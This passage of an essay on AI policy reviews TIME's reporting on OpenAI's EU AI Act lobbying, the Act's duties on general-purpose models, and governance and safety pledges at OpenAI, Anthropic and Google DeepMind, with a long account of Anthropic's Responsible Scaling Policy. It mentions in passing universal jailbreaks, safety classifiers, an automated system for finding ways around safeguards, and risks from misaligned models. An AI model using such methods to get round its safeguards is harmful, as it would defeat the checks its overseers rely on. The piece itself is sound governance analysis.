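OpenAI's lobbying did not contradict Altman's public support for regulation. In May 2023 he told the US Congress that he favoured a government agency to license the most powerful AI systems. A person can consistently believe that and also think that GPT-3 did not belong in the Act's high-risk category. OpenAI had also praised the Act's aims in the White Paper. Altman was open about disliking parts of the law. In London that month he said he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a warning he soon withdrew.

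The better complaint is that OpenAI had not published which clauses it had asked officials to remove, so people who heard Altman call for regulation could not compare his statements with his company's requests. Perrigo's story made that comparison possible, which is its least disputable achievement.

### What the law requires now

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. It does not label general-purpose AI high-risk by default. It sets two tiers of duties for the underlying models, which Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

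Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI says in its *EU AI Act* guidance for customers that it publishes these summaries. The second tier covers models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this tier. Providers of these models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties are binding, unlike AI companies' own voluntary safety policies.

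The final law also kept an exemption for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence a decision. This is close to what OpenAI had wanted for job descriptions and exam questions.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026. The new date for uses such as employment and education is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, it is August 2028. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that follows the law, reported when negotiators reached their deal that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the start of their enforcement on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus added bans, in effect since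 December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

As a result, the rules in force in December 2026 are nearly the reverse of what the companies argued for in 2022. OpenAI has enforceable duties as the developer of a model, while a firm that uses that model to screen job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk rules.

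### Later evidence of lobbying in Brussels

Later research has shown more clearly how much access companies had. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted at least 565 meetings about the Act between members of Parliament and business interests, a figure repeated in Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In a 2023 article, Social Europe reported that corporate interests accounted for 66% of members' meetings on AI so far that year, up from 56% in 2019–22. These numbers measure access, and a meeting may well not change a lawmaker's mind. Corporate Europe Observatory goes further in *Coded for Privileged Access*, saying that technology companies succeeded in watering down key duties on general-purpose AI. That may be true, but as with Perrigo's story, it is uncertain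 whether the lobbying caused the changes.

Once the law was in place, companies turned to the code of practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply. They pressed for a light touch, hoping to avoid large fines, according to The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe’s AI Act*. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that some of the lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would give way to American companies. Two days later Meyer (2025), in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, described an opposing coalition that included the film and music industries. OpenAI says it contributed to the code and endorsed it.

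In November 2025, while the Commission was preparing the Omnibus, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had criticised the Act's definition of "high-risk" as too broad. The delay to the high-risk rules gave them some relief, but it was also a concession to startups, which had complained about the rules' cost and complexity.

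## Safety pledges and company control at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A company's leaders can abandon a safety pledge that no law enforces. Much of Perrigo's reporting on the leading AI companies is therefore about who can overrule those leaders, and what the leaders do when keeping a promise would hurt the business.

### Who can overrule the managers

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the power to do this because a nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

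Perrigo and Naina Bajekal covered the crisis in TIME's profile of Altman as its 2023 CEO of the Year, which drew on interviews with more than 20 people in his circle. Two anonymous people familiar with the board's proceedings said that Altman had repeatedly heard complaints that he let people believe he agreed with them when he did not. The board never published its evidence. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust and that his conduct had not required it. The sequence of events is undisputed, however, and it shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little force if the staff and the main investor can leave with him.

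In May 2024, Perrigo wrote *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would in time elect most of its board. The trustees do not run the company, and they cannot dismiss its chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint new directors, who would then have to act. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it also makes the trustees a slower check. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so the pressure that restored Altman at OpenAI could arise there too.

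The trustees' power has since become harder to judge. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that by October 2026 they were entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors in the Trust's seats and three in the others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. The Trust therefore in effect had no majority while the seat was empty.

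Anthropic then went public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still generally elects a majority of the board, while a company that the seven co-founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only when many employees agree with it.

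OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's structure in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the corporation's directors, and one of its committees can halt a model's release on safety grounds. But mostly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation provides little outside oversight.

### How the original Responsible Scaling Policy worked

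Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy used "if-then" commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it replaced them. The company would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model reached a set threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If they were not ready, the 2023 text committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

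Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered its models at the time. ASL-3 added tighter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more.

The threat of a pause was supposed to give the whole company a reason to finish its safeguards on time. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would eventually write something like it into law. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks.

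The policy's weakness was that Anthropic did its own testing and judged the results. After the first year it disclosed several lapses, which are listed in its record of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These failures were small, but outsiders would probably not have found them if the company hadn't reported them.

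### Claude Opus 4 and the first real test

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It was the first model to trigger these stricter safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Perrigo (2025, *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*) that in internal tests the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

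The safeguards included stronger cybersecurity and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also paid people to find "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the model's protections across many questions. One researcher had earned $25,000 for finding one, which the company had patched.

Perrigo presented this as the first real test of the RSP, and Anthropic did what it had promised. He also warned that the RSP and similar policies at other companies were voluntary. A company could change its policy at will and judged its own compliance, and the only outside penalty for breaking the policy was damage to its reputation.

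Anthropic had changed the policy eight days before the launch. The previous version had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop only if they worked for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all of them. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. That may well be true, but the company still narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

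The test was also fairly easy. The safeguards were ready and, by Anthropic's account, affordable, so the company never had to choose between its promise and a release.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Nine months later Anthropic gave up the promise. Perrigo broke the news on February 24 in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), after interviewing Kaplan and reviewing the new policy. He reported that Anthropic had scrapped its commitment not to train or release models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

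Two new kinds of document partly replace the pledge. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the reasons for going ahead. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. Anthropic publicly grades its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as binding.

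Kaplan told Perrigo that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. The company has argued in writing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The hardest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against state hackers is "currently not possible".

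Anthropic was close to another threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model could do that work, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. The old rules were therefore about to become more demanding. The new policy has no such threshold, though this does not prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape the duty.

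Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure or making a U-turn. Anthropic did keep the safeguards already in use, which partly supports him. But it dropped the promise to stop, which was the part of the policy that could have cost it most. Anthropic itself describes the new approach as a change from the previous one. Kaplan's denial also doesn't settle the question of motive, because Anthropic had raised $30 billion that same month and a pause would have hurt its investors.

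Perrigo also spoke to Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Painter, who had read an early draft of the policy with Anthropic's permission, found the change understandable but took it as evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI and that safety methods are falling behind. He also worried about "frog-boiling", in which the danger could grow gradually and never force a decision because no fixed threshold would set off an alarm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an unnamed Anthropic board member defended the change, writing that the company preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

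### TIME's wording and the policy texts

Perrigo's headline is accurate, but his summary makes the old promise sound stricter than it was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required "models capable of causing catastrophic harm" to have safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". That falls short of a guarantee, and Anthropic decided what was acceptable. The old policy also had an exception in case competitors were reckless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces that exception through the policy's versions.

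| Version | When Anthropic must pause or delay | When it may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | The required safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness threatens imminent catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | The required safeguards are not ready | A rival has passed, or soon will pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.4 (2026) | It has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; or all relevant rivals can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs | It no longer has a significant lead; or it has matched its rivals |

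The last row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose changelog lists no changes to these scenarios since February. The two conditions Perrigo reported correspond roughly to the first scenario. He separately mentioned the promise to match competitors, but did not mention that it can also require a delay.

Both scenarios are narrow. "Highly capable" means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The first scenario also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the second requires strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. AI companies keep much of this information secret, so Anthropic will rarely be able to show that either scenario applies.

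### Whether the old promise was binding

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and wrote that their first goal was to make companies work on safeguards with urgency. He argued that the RSP had always been open to revision, so Anthropic was entitled to change it when parts stopped serving that goal. He acknowledged that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

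A commenter on the same post replied that no Anthropic employee had ever told them the policy depended on what rivals did. At most, employees had said the company would revise it as it learned more. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a general condition on the pause, but only in a footnote. The 2023 version had just an emergency exception, which covered little more than a rogue developer about to cause a disaster. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to amend the policy, but this does not answer the complaint, because people who heard that Anthropic would learn and adjust had no reason to expect it to drop the pause when competition became intense. One person's memory of private conversations is weak evidence of what employees generally said, but Williams and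 Freund also found that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, because using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much its models added to the overall risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

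Their remaining concerns are serious. A company that reports an unacceptable risk but releases the model anyway will cause much less alarm than one that stops work. Other companies may weaken their own pledges without adding new disclosures. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades itself and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. These promises would have been cheap and would not have depended on anyone else.

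They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned more. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also proposed a pause that month, but said it had to be coordinated because a unilateral pause would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported.

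### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust and the board already had to approve a report if Anthropic justified going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its rivals'. Version 3.4, the latest known version, took effect on July 8. It requires Anthropic to give the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

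Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. It now depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed with help from AI, so that two years of normal progress fit into one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer would need an 81-fold gain in one year to meet the threshold. If AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, the threshold is not met.

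On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing is about the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement is about a single model.

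A finding like this would have immediately raised the question of whether Anthropic had to stop under its 2023 approach. The current policy requires the company to monitor, test and report, but a mandatory delay still depends on competitors. On November 30, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development was "infeasible and undesirable".

But in the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to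 help improve its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The delay is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down once it was no longer obliged to. It is also hard to reconcile with Kaplan's argument in February, since the company evidently now thinks a short unilateral delay is worthwhile. Still, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it when satisfied with its own progress. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise such steps over time.

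The new disclosures have appeared largely as promised. Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. In October it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met a Roadmap goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards. The company itself judged that it had met the goal, but METR agreed that month to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices independently, which partly answers the complaint that it grades itself.

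### Google DeepMind's workers and the military

Perrigo reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained an assurance that the military would never use their technology. DeepMind has no separate trust or nonprofit to enforce that assurance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google and failed.

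In August 2024 Perrigo revealed that nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations. The letter, dated May 16, cited his earlier reporting that Google supplied cloud services to Israel's defence ministry. The signatories said military work went against DeepMind's mission and Google's published AI principles. They wanted leaders to investigate which military customers used DeepMind's technology, cut off their access and set up a body to prevent such use in future.

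Google replied that it followed its AI principles and that its Israeli government contract, Project Nimbus, was for ordinary cloud computing and "not directed at" sensitive or classified military work connected with weapons or intelligence. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, had said that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Neither answer fully addressed the workers' concern about what customers did with general-purpose technology, because a company can refuse to build weapons and still sell computing power to an army. One worker told Perrigo that they had received no meaningful response.

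In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The workers could no longer appeal to that promise, which shows how little protection a voluntary principle gives when the company can drop it.

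In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a safety pledge. Google and other AI companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about the risks of their most advanced systems. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no safety report for weeks, and the first version had few details, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The lawmakers objected that the public could not see the test results when it began using the model. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.
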